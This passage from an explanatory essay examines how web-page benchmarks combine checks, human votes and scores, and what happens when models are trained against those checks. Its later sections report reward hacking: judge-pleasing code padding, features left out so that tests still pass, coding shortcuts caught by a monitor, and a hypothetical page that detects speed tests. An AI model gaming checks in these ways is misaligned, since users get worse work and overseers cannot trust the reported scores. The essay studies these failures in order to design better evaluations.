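The verdicts in the last column are not from the paper. The first reason applies to most of the cases, and a zero would make no sense in those. For example, nearly every language model lacks a visual alignment score on 485 requests, presumably because those users didn't mention appearance. But a planner that never finishes loading has failed its user completely. If GPT-4o's 1,495 pages with a speed score averaged 90, counting its 77 unscored pages as zeros would lower the average to 85.6.

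The claim that the number of pages without a score is similar across models can also mislead. Media quality, a metric for pictures and videos, had no score on 1,425 of GLM-4.5's pages and 1,552 of Qwen3-Coder-Plus's. That left 147 scored pages for GLM-4.5 and only 20 for Qwen3-Coder-Plus.

The media quality metric keeps its full weight however few pages it covers. MiniMax Agent had a very high average for media quality, 1.35, based on only 25 of its 165 pages. The published figures imply that this average contributed more than 3 of the 4.43 points that put the agent in sixth place (own calculation).

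*LongWebBench* takes the opposite approach and keeps empty, truncated and placeholder files in the test so that they count as failures. This is fairer to models that reliably deliver a page, but Lighthouse can give a nearly empty page a high score, so a placeholder may not count as a failure. It is safer to record "doesn't apply" and "failed" as different results and leave only "doesn't apply" out of the average.

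## How else can checks be joined to comparisons?

In a weighted sum, a good score on one measure can make up for a bad score on another, at a rate the benchmark maker sets in advance. Suppose page A, the green planner, scores 80 for preference and 40 on the checks, while page B, the white one, scores 60 and 90. If the checks have weight w and preference has weight 1 − w, A gets 80 − 40w and B gets 60 + 30w, so B wins when w is above 2/7, or about 0.29. Other rules for combining the scores limit this trade-off or rule it out.

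The table applies the other rules to the same scores.

| Rule | Setting | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | A page needs at least 30 on the checks | A |
| Gate | A page needs at least 50 on the checks | B, because A is out |
| Minimum level, equal weights | Check points above 50 don't count | A, by 60 to 55 |
| Minimum level, equal weights | Check points above 70 don't count | B, by 65 to 60 |
| Tie-break | Checks count only if preferences are equal | A |
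| Evidence | Voters see the check results before they vote | Unknown without new votes |
| Regression | Removes the checks' effect on votes, here 0.2 preference points per check point | A, by 30 points instead of 20 |
| Side-by-side reporting | Readers see both scores | Neither |

### Gates

A gate is a check that a page must pass before anything else about it counts. The most common gate for web pages asks only whether there is a working page to look at. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *WebVibe*, use one in the score with which they train website-building models:

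score = g × (0.5 × F + 0.5 × V)

F is the share of functional checks that the site passes, and V is a judge model's rating of how closely the site matches reference screenshots. The gate, g, is 1 if the code is complete, starts without runtime errors and displays something. Otherwise g is 0, which makes the whole score 0. For sites that pass the gate, a high F can still make up for a low V, or the reverse.

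*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar gate in both training and testing. Its software takes screenshots when the page has loaded and again one and two seconds later. In training, a page scores zero if any required screenshot is invalid. This stops the judge from rewarding code that looks plausible but doesn't run.

This gate doesn't measure how close a failed page came to working. In a benchmark, a page with one missing bracket would score the same zero as an empty file. Only about 40% of the pages in *ReLook* rendered properly at the start of training, so most attempts scored zero. The researchers added an instruction to write code that a browser can run, and the share rose to about 80% by the end of training.

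A gate's result also depends on the test environment. The browser in *ReLook* has no network access and blocks pop-up messages and several other functions. A planner that needs any of these features could work in an ordinary browser but fail the test.

In an arena, the simplest way to apply a gate is to award the win automatically when only one page passes. The filters in *WebDevJudge* and *Interaction-as-a-Judge* discard the pair instead, which in an arena would keep the failure from affecting the ranking.

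Some gates allow a partial fault. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a paper on training language models with checklists, separates essential criteria from additional ones. An answer scores zero if it clearly fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Under this rule, a planner whose shopping list works but occasionally lists lentils twice would stay in the comparison, because it has only one partial fault.

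A gate can also cover only part of the score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes groups of criteria that earn points only if all criteria in the group are met. Suppose adding, editing and deleting recipes are worth 10 points each. A planner that can't delete normally gets 20 of the 30 points, but if the three form a group, it gets none of them and keeps only its points for everything else. Grouping makes sense when the functions are of little use separately. That is doubtful here, since many people would use a planner that can't delete.

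### Minimum levels

With a minimum level, a page loses points for falling short but gains nothing for exceeding it. This rule suits text contrast, since readers need about 4.5 to 1, and a page with 15 to 1 isn't three times as good. The benchmark maker caps each check score at the minimum level when calculating the total.

Someone still has to choose the level, and in the two-page example, raising it from 50 to 70 changes the winner. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) instead estimates the limits from the answers being compared. It finds a typical low score and a typical high score, then ignores differences below the low score or above the high one.

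This avoids an arbitrary choice, but the limits change with the group. If nearly every model wrote pale text, the typical high score would be low, and the one page with readable text would get little credit for it. A fixed level from WCAG doesn't have this problem, so it seems the better choice wherever a sound standard exists.

Once every page passes a check, the check can no longer rank them. When every answer passes a criterion during training, *RuACT* (2026) has a model propose finer versions of it and keeps up to three that some answers pass and others fail. The old and new criteria share the original weight, so the quality they test doesn't count for more just because it has more tests.

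A benchmark should make only some of its checks stricter. "The shopping list works" could become "the shopping list combines the lentils from two recipes", which matters to the cook. But if all the meal planners have readable text, a finer contrast test would only rank them by differences that readers can't see.

### Tie-breaks

Checks can also serve as a tie-break, used only when people have no preference. No web benchmark seems to do this yet, and it would affect a minority of votes. According to Vichare and colleagues, voters in WebDev Arena chose a winner in about 74% of comparisons, called 7.8% a tie and rated both pages bad in 18%. When voters rated both pages bad, a check could at least distinguish a page that didn't open from one that did. A tie-break is harder to justify for ordinary ties, because a voter who found two pages equally good has already given an answer.

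Benchmark makers could also apply tie-breaks to whole models whose scores are too close to separate, but this can produce contradictions. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) gave these scores on 12 January:

| Place | Developer | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Anthropic | 1480 | 1470–1490 |
| 3 | OpenAI | 1476 | 1460–1492 |
| 5 | Google | 1453 | 1444–1462 |

Anthropic's model is ahead of Google's, since their intervals don't overlap. OpenAI's interval overlaps with both, so the checks would decide how its model ranks against each. If Google's model did better on the checks than OpenAI's, and OpenAI's did better than Anthropic's, the ranking would be circular, with each model above one of the others and below the third. A benchmark could avoid this by sorting the models into fixed bands first, but then two almost identical models could end up in different bands.

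A tie-break's influence also depends on how many people have voted. As votes come in, the intervals narrow and the checks decide fewer places in the ranking, even though a broken phone layout matters as much as before. In July 2025, Arena began giving more weight to rare pairings, which widened the intervals and created more ties. If Arena had used checks as tie-breaks, this statistical change alone would have given them more influence.

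### Showing the results to voters and judges

A benchmark can also show the check results to whoever makes the comparison, instead of combining the scores afterwards. *RefCraft* gives them to its judge model, which can then treat the same fault differently on different pages. For example, clipped cards matter a great deal on a weekly planner but hardly at all on a page meant for a wall display.

Extra evidence can make a judge agree less with human labels, so its effect has to be tested. In *WebDevJudge*, Li and colleagues varied what the judges saw. When GPT-4.1 compared two pages, it matched 60.6% of the human labels with screenshots alone, 69.6% with the code alone and 70.3% with both. But when it scored each page separately, adding the screenshot to the code lowered agreement from 62.7% to 60.9%. The verdicts also don't show how much weight the judge gave to each piece of evidence.

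Arenas could show the check results to human voters too, though none appears to have tried it. The wording would matter, because voters could weigh a description such as "On a phone, Saturday and Sunday are off the screen" for themselves, while "Layout score: 40" might just lead them to pick the page with the higher number.

Votes cast with this information are also no longer independent of the checks. If the audit wrongly reports a missing label, voters may repeat the mistake, and their votes will seem to confirm the audit. An arena could avoid this by showing the results to only a random half of its voters. The difference between the halves would show how much people care about a fault once they know about it, which ordinary votes can't show if voters never notice the fault.

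### Adding checks to the Bradley–Terry model

Check results can also go into the Bradley–Terry model itself:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ(x_A − x_B))

The β values are the two models' strengths, on a scale where a gap of 1 equals about 174 rating points. The x values are the check results for the two pages, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The software estimates the strengths and γ together from all the votes.

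γ measures how strongly a difference on the check goes together with winning, for two models of equal strength. Suppose x is 1 if the shopping list works and 0 if it doesn't, and γ comes out at 1.1. A working list then multiplies the odds of winning by e^1.1, or about 3, so a page with a working list beats one with a broken list 75% of the time. If γ is close to 0, the check has no visible connection with the votes.

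Arena uses this method to control for style in its rankings of text answers. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain that they wanted to measure each model's strength separately from the effects of length and formatting. The features are the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. They divide each difference by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

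The original post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), gives a coefficient of 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for any of the formatting features. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Without length in the model, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. The γ for one web check would likewise depend on which other checks are in the model.

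### The trap in controlling for a check

The strengths this regression estimates exclude the effect of the feature. That is the purpose of style control, but excluding the effect of broken functions would be a serious mistake. Suppose two models design equally attractive planners. The first model's shopping lists always work, and the second model's work half the time. With γ at 1.1, the first model wins 50% of the votes when both lists work and 75% when the second model's list is broken, or 62.5% overall.

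| Method | Gap between the two models |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 89 points |
| Bradley–Terry, controlling for whether the list works | 0 points |

The second method rates the models as equally good, although half of one model's shopping lists are broken. A similar problem affects pages A and B in the first table. If each check point adds 0.2 preference points, A's 50-point deficit on the checks has already lowered its score with voters by 10 points. The regression adds those points back, so A increases its lead even though it has more faults.

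Whether to control for a feature therefore depends on whether it should count. In May 2026, Arena found that in chats it had converted into comparisons, models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier answers. Removing that effect is clearly right, because the advantage has nothing to do with the quality of the new answer.

Length is a less clear case, since some long answers are better because they explain more. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this and describe their analysis as observational. Arena later extended the method to emojis and tone, and similarly warned that cheerful answers may also be better ones. In August 2025, it returned its search ranking to plain Bradley–Terry by default, because style had different effects in search.

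The regression can still be useful for studying voters. A researcher could report γ for each check without changing the published ranking. Estimating γ requires some models whose pages sometimes pass the check and sometimes fail it. If every page from one model passed and every page from another failed, the researcher couldn't use the votes between those two to separate the effect of the check from the difference in strength.

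For faults that voters can't notice, γ should be near zero, so controlling for them changes nothing and models still aren't penalized for them. A benchmark maker could instead choose a value for each check and add it to the models' strengths, but that would again be a weighted sum.

### Reporting the scores side by side

The simplest alternative is not to combine the scores at all. Arena's web ranking of June 2026 showed each leading model's score next to its price:

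| Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1654 | $40 |
| GLM-5.2 (Max) | 1593 | $3.65 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1471 | $0.76 |

These models are on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other model is both better and cheaper. GLM-5.2 costs less than a tenth as much as Claude Fable 5 and, by the Bradley–Terry formula, would win about 41% of the votes between them. Arena lets readers decide whether that is a good deal, since the answer depends on the buyer.

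A benchmark could replace the price with check results. Pages A and B would both be on the frontier, because each beats the other on one measure. Arena already publishes separate web rankings for different categories of request, but they all use votes. It also ranks agents separately on particular behaviours, and in October 2026 it added an Alignment Index that covers failures such as unauthorised actions.

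Separate scores also make a badly designed measure easier to find. Until September 2026, Arena's steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user had corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, while one that got things right the first time earned none. Arena noticed and changed the definition, but the flaw might have lasted longer if the score had been one of 24 parts of a total.

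The main drawback is that the frontier stops being helpful as measures are added. If 14 models had unrelated scores, about 3 would be on the frontier with two measures, 6 with three, and nearly all 14 with nine (own calculation). Real measures overlap, so fewer models would be on it, but most readers still couldn't tell from a nine-column table which model is best, and many will look only at the first column.

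Scores reported side by side can also depend on each other. In an experiment with newly trained models, Chi and colleagues reported how often sites built successfully and, separately, how often they won comparisons, counting only sites that built and rendered. A model that failed on all the difficult requests could still win often because only its easy pages would be compared, and readers need both figures to notice this.

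### Which failures should nothing make up for?

Almost everyone would accept a gate for pages that don't open, but a gate for accessibility is more controversial. One argument for it is that EU law generally requires businesses such as online shops and banks to make their services accessible, however attractive their pages are. A model that builds shops with unlabelled payment forms leaves the businesses that use it with a legal problem.

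Another argument against a weighted sum is that the people who benefit from a page's strengths may not be the people harmed by its faults. Beautiful photographs can make up for a recipe form without labels in the score, but they don't help a blind cook who can't use the form to add a recipe. Averaging makes sense when the same person enjoys the strengths and puts up with the faults, but much less sense when a fault keeps someone from using the page at all.

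There are also strong arguments against such gates. A gate that allowed no violations would have left nothing to rank among the 90 sites that Huq and colleagues tested. It would also reject a good prototype of a planner over low-contrast captions, even if the user only wanted to show a colleague the idea quickly. The legal argument doesn't apply to that user either, since a private prototype isn't a service to the public.

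A false alarm also does more harm at a gate, where it removes the page, than in a weighted sum, where it takes off a few points. With the browser agent that Li and colleagues tested, a gate that required three functions to work would remove about two in three flawless pages, if the agent's errors were independent. Even with an agent that wrongly failed only 5% of working functions, the gate would remove one in seven.

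The two sides mostly have different faults in mind. A caption with a contrast of 4.48 is a small nuisance, and whoever commissioned the page can see it and decide whether to fix it. An unlabelled form may be just as easy to fix, but it stops some people completely, and a sighted developer may never notice. This suggests using a gate for barriers in the main task, such as when a user can't add a recipe with a keyboard or a screen reader, and ordinary deductions for the rest. An audit score isn't suitable for this gate, because many pale captions can lower it more than one missing label.

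A person could then confirm each failure before the page is removed. If 10% of 1,000 pages failed and each took five minutes to check, the review would take a little over eight hours. It would catch false alarms but not the barriers that the software missed.

The purpose of the page matters too, but short requests rarely mention it. "Build a recipe planner" could come from someone who wants a quick sketch or from a charity about to publish the page for thousands of visitors. A benchmark could therefore publish one ranking without the accessibility gate, for prototypes, and another with it, for pages that are ready to publish. Models whose pages resemble A would do well in the first and badly in the second.

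## What happens when models are tuned to pass the checks?

Publishing an accessibility gate gives developers a reason to fix their models' unlabelled forms, but also to do anything else that gets a page through the gate. Goodhart's law describes this risk: a measure tends to fail once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the Qwen team on training coding models, applies the law to AI. It argues that any test is only a stand-in for what the user wants, and that a model in training learns to exploit the difference.

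Tuning a model to pass checks can go wrong on a web page in two ways. A page can pass a check without having the property the check is meant to measure, as when every photograph has the alternative text "image" or the page cuts off a table to fit a phone screen. Or the property can improve while something unmeasured gets worse. For example, an agent might make the recipe planner's grey text easier to read by darkening it, but break the shopping list in the process. A stricter version of the same check may catch the first kind of failure, but catching the second requires a separate check of whatever got worse.

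### Asking agents for accessible pages

The simplest way to tune a model is to give it instructions, as Huq and colleagues did in the second half of their study of 90 AI-built sites. They had the same agents and models rebuild 24 of the sites with a Skill, a file of instructions, sometimes accompanied by scripts, that an agent reads when its task fits the Skill's description.

The researchers found 3,658 Skills on GitHub whose main purpose was web accessibility, and chose two from the 50 most widely copied. One is a general Skill that covers many WCAG criteria and explains how to audit a page. The other is a contrast Skill with three scripts that check colours. The researchers edited both descriptions so that agents would use the Skills unprompted after building the site.

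| Average over 24 sites | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with too little contrast | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional tests passed | 97.44% | 78.43% | 94.27% |

Both Skills improved accessibility, though no site became fully accessible and five of the 24 scored lower with the general Skill than without it. The contrast gains are unlikely to come from gaming, because the check measures almost exactly what the criterion requires. But the general Skill also lowered functional correctness by 19 points, which is a clear case of the second failure.

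Huq and colleagues don't trace the cause of this loss. They compare it with earlier studies in which extra requirements for coding style or security also made agents' code less correct, and they recommend rerunning the functional tests after every accessibility repair.

The averages for each project suggest that the Skill may have done little harm to most sites but broken a few completely. The eight travel journals' average functional score fell from 100 to 87.50, as it would if one site failed every test and the other seven passed them all. The eight meal planners' average fell from 93.06 to 62.50, which would fit three total failures and five perfect sites. Other patterns could give the same averages. If this one is right, opening each site at the end might have revealed most of the damage. Part of the accessibility gain would also be doubtful, since a site that barely works has fewer elements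 for the audit to flag. The study published results for every site, so this explanation can be checked.

Some accessibility repairs also created new barriers. Agents gave buttons longer accessible names that no longer contained the visible words. The name "Remove lentil soup from Tuesday" gives a screen-reader user more information than "Delete", but if the button shows "Delete", voice control may not respond when a user says that word.

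The three blind testers tried one rebuilt site from each project. In the nine comparisons, they reported fewer problems five times, the same number three times and more once. The total fell from 38 to 32. The general Skill seems to have helped people a little as well as raising the score, but with only three testers, this is weak evidence.

The contrast Skill seems to be the better trade-off, since it improved accessibility about as much as the general Skill with roughly a sixth of the functional loss. One reason may be that it involved a narrow change that a script could confirm. Agents ran accessibility checks on 19 of the 24 sites with the contrast Skill, compared with 11 with the general Skill.

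### Training on audit results

Developers can also build a check into a model's training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. A common method, GRPO, has the model build several pages for the same request and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

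Training then makes the code in pages with a positive advantage more likely and the code in the others less likely.

Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *A11YN*, used a reward based only on accessibility violations. Each page starts with 2 points. It loses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 for every faulty element, depending on whether axe-core rates the violation as minor, moderate, serious or critical, and the reward can't fall below zero. Here is how this would work for four invented versions of the recipe planner:

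| Planner | Violations | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form, calendar and shopping list | 7 serious | 0 | −1.21 |
| The same, with better colours | 4 serious, 1 critical | 0.4 | −0.73 |
| The same, with good colours and labels | 2 moderate | 1.6 | +0.73 |
| Heading and photographs only | None | 2.0 | +1.21 |

Training reinforces the last planner most strongly, although nobody can plan a meal with it, because the reward includes nothing for doing what the user asked. A second term in the training penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which probably stops it from producing only empty pages.

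Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, on 6,800 requests and tested it on 300 others. Severity-weighted violations per page element fell by 60%. The researchers report that the pages looked as good and matched the requests as well as before.

| Severity | Faulty elements before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 0 | – |
| Moderate | 1,149 | 231 | −80% |
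| Serious | 978 | 481 | −51% |
| Critical | 40 | 24 | −40% |

Each critical violation carries the largest penalty, but critical violations fell by the smallest percentage. They were so rare that they added only 16 points to the total penalty before training, compared with about 230 for the moderate violations and 293 for the serious ones. Because the penalty counted elements, training gave the model little reward for fixing the worst faults.

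The model may also have learned to leave things out. The published figures imply that its pages had about a tenth fewer elements than before training (own calculation, from rounded figures), but this small change could have many causes and is at most a hint. The incentive to leave things out is clearer from another model in the comparison. Claude Sonnet 4's pages had about three times as many elements as those of the untrained Qwen model and fewer violations per element. Yet their average penalty was about 4.1 points, and a page with that penalty would get a reward of zero. The untrained model's average penalty was 1.8, which leaves 0.2 points. Dividing the penalty by the number of elements, as the researchers do in their evaluation, would have treated large pages more fairly.

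Axe-core supplied both the reward and the test results, so the study shows that a model can learn to avoid the faults axe-core detects, but not whether accessibility improved beyond them. The score would also have improved if the model had started to write "image" as the alternative text for every photograph, though nobody has shown that it did. A second audit tool and human review of a sample of the descriptions would help to determine whether accessibility improved more broadly.

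The same audit can improve a page without any training. FeedA11y, a method by Suh, Malek and colleagues, gives the model the audit report on its own page and prompts it to fix the violations. In the comparison by Yoon and colleagues, three steps of FeedA11y lowered the untrained model's weighted violation rate from 0.38 to 0.21, a drop of 45%. Training lowered the rate further and requires no extra computation for each new page, but developers can use FeedA11y on models they can't train.

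Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026) suggest using judge models to reward qualities that audits miss, such as whether a description fits its image. Their judges found 80% to 92% of deliberately inserted faults. This is promising, but training a model against such a judge would also reward descriptions that the judge accepts and a blind reader finds useless, which tests with inserted faults don't check for.

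### A reward based mostly on looks

*WebGen-R1* describes a model trained with a broader reward that combines appearance, error logs and a gate. The model fills in a ready-made React template instead of writing a whole project. Software first checks that the required files and commands are there, then installs, builds and opens the site. A site that fails at any of these stages gets a reward of zero, which also saves the cost of judging it. Sites that get through are scored as

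reward = V + 0.1 × E + 0.1 × T

V is a score from 0 to 5 that GPT-4o gives to screenshots of the site, mainly for appearance. E is 1 if the site logs no errors and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if the model wrote out its reasoning in the required format.

The highest possible reward is 5.2, so an empty error log is worth about 2% of it. Suppose one planner logs an error and gets 4.5 for looks, while a plainer one logs none and gets 4.2. If both have the right reasoning format, the first planner gets the higher reward, 4.6 to 4.4. The plainer one would get the full 0.1 for an empty error log even if its "Shopping list" button did nothing, because a dead button doesn't log an error.

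Before this training, the base model, again Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned from 600 example sites written by GPT-4.1. The table shows the effect of each stage, with two larger models for comparison. A browser agent ran the functional tests, which weren't part of the reward.

| Model | Appearance (0 to 5) | Functional success | Sites that rendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.73 | 1.59% | 30.56% |
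| Examples only | 3.24 | 20.08% | 30.69% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.06 | 18.23% | 26.82% |
| Both (WebGen-R1) | 3.94 | 29.21% | 95.89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.67 | 30.25% | 42.86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.90 | 57.72% | 84.00% |

Reinforcement learning alone didn't make more sites render, despite the gate. It worked much better once the model had learned from the examples how to structure a project. Functional success also rose without being directly rewarded, presumably in part because a site has to open before its buttons can work.

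But the reward is a poor guide to which model is best. WebGen-R1 scored slightly higher on appearance than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was only about half as successful on the functional tests. A developer who looked only at the score used in training would have picked the wrong model for anyone who needs a working shopping list. (Some sites may also be missing from the rendering figures. The benchmark has 101 requests, and no whole number of sites out of 101 gives 95.89%.)

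GPT-4o judged appearance in both training and testing, so some of the gain in looks may be specific to its scoring. Three developers' ratings of 101 sites had a correlation of 0.76 with the reward, which is good evidence that the reward tracks what people like. GPT-4o could still overrate pages from a model trained on its scores, because a correlation can be strong even if every score is too high.

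The researchers also tried four weights, from 0 to 1, for each of the two small terms. Smaller weights on the error log generally produced better-looking sites, and more of them rendered. Large weights on it tended to lower functional success when the weight on the reasoning format was small. So giving more weight to the term meant to represent function could make sites work less well. The researchers point out that this term, E, is all or nothing, which makes it a cruder signal than the score for looks. Another possible reason is that a site with fewer features has fewer chances to log an error. The researchers also warn that a reward based only on looks may constrain the site's logic too little. The experiment didn't test a reward without the score for looks.

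Other rewards give more weight to how the page works when software operates it. Jiang and colleagues base half of theirs on functional checks. *CogEvol* (2026), which covers interactive pages for students, bases 30% of its reward on a scripted test of the controls, 40% on visual quality and 30% on content. Its judges see screenshots and, for content, the code without styling, so a model can't earn points just by saying it built a control. But the screenshots show only the desktop version, so the judges can't tell whether the layout breaks on a phone.

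### Where the gaming is visible

The audit-trained model may have gamed its checks, but there is more direct evidence of gaming from research that tracks how a model's output changes during training. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team trained models on web tasks with different judges. Some were static judges, which are given screenshots or code but don't use the page. Models learned to raise their scores from these judges by writing longer and longer CSS and JavaScript. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

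The team's alternative is an interactive judge. A model plans a list of actions, a script carries them out in a browser, and the judge scores the recording together with the code. With this judge, code length stayed stable and the trained models did better on test tasks. The judge still reads the code, so padding it could still raise the score, but padding that does nothing in the browser should help much less.

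Chi and colleagues found something similar with reward models trained on votes from Code Arena. One reward model was given only the code of each page, while another was given only recordings of software using the page. They used each reward model to train a copy of Qwen-3.5-9B on about 14,000 requests, excluding games, and tested the trained copies on 600 other requests. To save money, they had the software in the recordings choose at random among actions likely to have an effect, such as pressing buttons.

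| Reward based on | Sites that failed to build | Length of code |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 18.7% | – |
| Recordings only | 11.5% | 35.7% shorter |

The two models otherwise built pages of comparable quality. The recording-trained model's win rate against the original Qwen model rose by 6.7 percentage points, but Arena's own automated judge decided the comparisons, not people, and they included only sites that built and rendered. The figure also measures the gain over the original model, not over the code-trained one.

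Each trained model scored highest on the reward model used to train it, as Chi and colleagues expected. Both reward models were built from the same kind of votes, but they ranked the trained models differently. This shows why a developer shouldn't report success based on the training reward alone.

Checking only the code can also mislead an agent that repairs its own work. In another experiment, Chi and colleagues gave GPT 5.6 Luna games with broken features and five attempts to fix them. It repaired 75.5% when it could play the game between attempts, but only 55.4% when it could only read the code. Its reports of success were also further from a stronger model's verdict when it could only read the code.

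Testing a page by using it doesn't prevent the second failure, however. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model mostly on requests for small games. A browser agent played each game, and a judge scored the screenshots and the results of the agent's actions. Training with this reward alone made the games work better but look worse. The model could raise its score by simplifying the design and leaving out features, as long as a few easily tested interactions still worked. The judge was supposed to consider looks, but it tended to miss the decline when function improved.

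Their remedy compares each page with a reference page that a capable model built for the same request:

reward = (interaction score − visual loss) / 100

The visual loss runs from 0 to 100 and is zero if the new page looks at least as good as the reference. A planner that works well (85) but looks much worse than the reference (a loss of 20) gets 0.65, while one that works slightly less well (75) with no visual loss gets 0.75. Because the judge has to assess looks separately, good function can't hide a worse appearance. Wang and colleagues report that this prevented the decline. A page earns no extra points for looking better than the reference, so the model has no incentive to sacrifice function for further visual improvement. But an unusual design could lose points only because the judge prefers the reference's style.

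The clearest record of cheating comes from ordinary programming tasks. The Qwen team logged everything a model did while fixing bugs in existing software. Some of its successful fixes came from shortcuts, such as looking up the original solution online. The team then trained a version with a monitor that detected such shortcuts and reduced the reward for them.

| Average over three benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
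|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests honestly | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a suspected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total (own calculation) | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A benchmark that recorded only passes would rank the monitored model lower, although it solved far more tasks honestly. The same monitor measured the outcome, so it counted any shortcut it didn't recognise as an honest solution. The team tried to limit this by regularly reviewing what the model did and adding new patterns to the monitor.

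### Pages that recognise a speed test

A page can also behave differently when it is being tested. Browsers identify themselves with a short text, and a page could check that text for the name of a testing tool. If it found one, the green planner could leave out its photographs and most of its scripts, then load everything for ordinary visitors. The speed score would be accurate, but only for a version of the page that users never see.

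This trick requires code that identifies the testing tool, which a developer would have to write on purpose and would find hard to explain innocently. A subtler version holds back parts of the page until the user's first action, without identifying the tool. Lighthouse never scrolls or taps, so it doesn't measure those parts. A model trained on speed scores could learn to build pages this way even if it can't recognize a test, because pages that wait would get higher rewards. No published study seems to have found a model doing this, so for AI-built pages the risk is inferred from how the score works.

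It would also be hard to say when such a page counts as cheating. Loading Thursday's photograph only when the user scrolls down to it is good practice, since many visitors never get that far. Loading the code for the "Add recipe" button only when someone taps the screen also raises the speed score, but the first person to tap the button has to wait for it to work.

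## How can a benchmark test that its checks have not taken over?

Pages that delay their code until the first tap can rise in a speed ranking without getting faster for the person who taps. Benchmark makers can't foresee every such trick, but they can test whether their scores still measure what they are supposed to.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. A web benchmark usually claims to show which model builds the best pages, but it may instead show which model's pages pass the easiest checks. The following seven steps can help its makers find out.

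### 1. Remove each component in turn

Recalculate the ranking without one component, put it back, and repeat with the next. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, measures the effect as an average shift:

average shift = sum of |old place − new place| / number of items ranked

Here is the result for four of the nine perspectives in *WebCoderBench*, which ranks 14 systems (own calculation):

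| Perspective removed | Assigned weight | Average shift in places | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 9.0% | 1.1 | 4 |
| Maintainability | 9.6% | 1.0 | 6 |
| Accessibility | 9.9% | 0.7 | 2 |
| Performance | 11.5% | 0.6 | 2 |

Among these four, the perspectives with larger weights affect the ranking less. The same test can show how much a model's rank depends on the appearance of its pages. In *WebCraftBench*, appearance makes up a third of the total, and without it GPT-5.6 Sol would fall from second place to seventh (own calculation).

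The makers can judge whether a shift of one place is large by recalculating the full ranking from random halves of the requests. If this also moves models by about one place, removing the component changes the ranking no more than chance does.

Removing a check may barely change the ranking even if the check has a lot of influence. For example, if two contrast checks nearly always agree, removing either one changes little, though together they may determine the ranking. It therefore helps to also remove whole groups, such as all the accessibility checks.

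A check can be useful even if removing it barely changes the ranking. In the OECD handbook's example, an index of technology in 23 countries, removing two of the eight indicators left 18 countries in the same place. The handbook suggests leaving such indicators out for simplicity. That seems like poor advice for a web benchmark if the check guards against a fault that current models happen to avoid.

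The handbook also varied several choices at once, including the weights and the rule for combining the indicators. Countries moved almost three places on average, and the combining rule mattered most. South Korea came fifth with a weighted sum but sixteenth with a geometric mean, which penalises low scores on single indicators more heavily. Benchmark makers should therefore choose a rule, such as a weighted sum or a gate, before they fine-tune the weights.

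The remaining steps are needed because even a perfectly stable ranking can be worthless, as a ranking of models by code length might be.

### 2. Compare effective weights with assigned ones

This step shows whether each component influences the ranking as much as the ranking's makers intended. Paruolo and colleagues prefer a measure of influence that can't be negative. If the relationship between a component and the total is roughly linear, this measure is their squared correlation. In the paper's example, an imaginary dean gives the components of an index equal weights, but teaching has almost three times as much influence as publications.

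However, a check can correlate strongly with the total score even if its own weight is tiny. For example, a label check will do so if models that write good labels also build working shopping lists. Removing the label check would reveal this, because the ranking would hardly change. A single very weak model can also distort the figures, as GPT-4o did in *WebCoderBench*, so it helps to calculate them with and without that model.

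### 3. Ask what each check adds

The first step is to try to predict the check's results from the other checks. The second is to predict people's votes with and without the check, and to test both predictions on votes that were not used to fit them.

| Finding | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The other checks already predict it | Two tools flag the same pale captions | Merge them |
| It adds information about votes | The shopping list works | Keep it, but avoid counting it twice |
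| It adds information, but not about votes | Form fields have labels | Keep it if affected users confirm that it matters |

Double counting is easy to overlook. If a page has already lost votes because its shopping list is broken, deducting points for the same fault gives that fault more weight than the benchmark's makers intended.

Bean and colleagues describe a more general principle, that a test's results should correlate with those of tests that measure similar things, and only with those. The results of a label check, for example, should correlate much more strongly with screen-reader users' reports than with page length.

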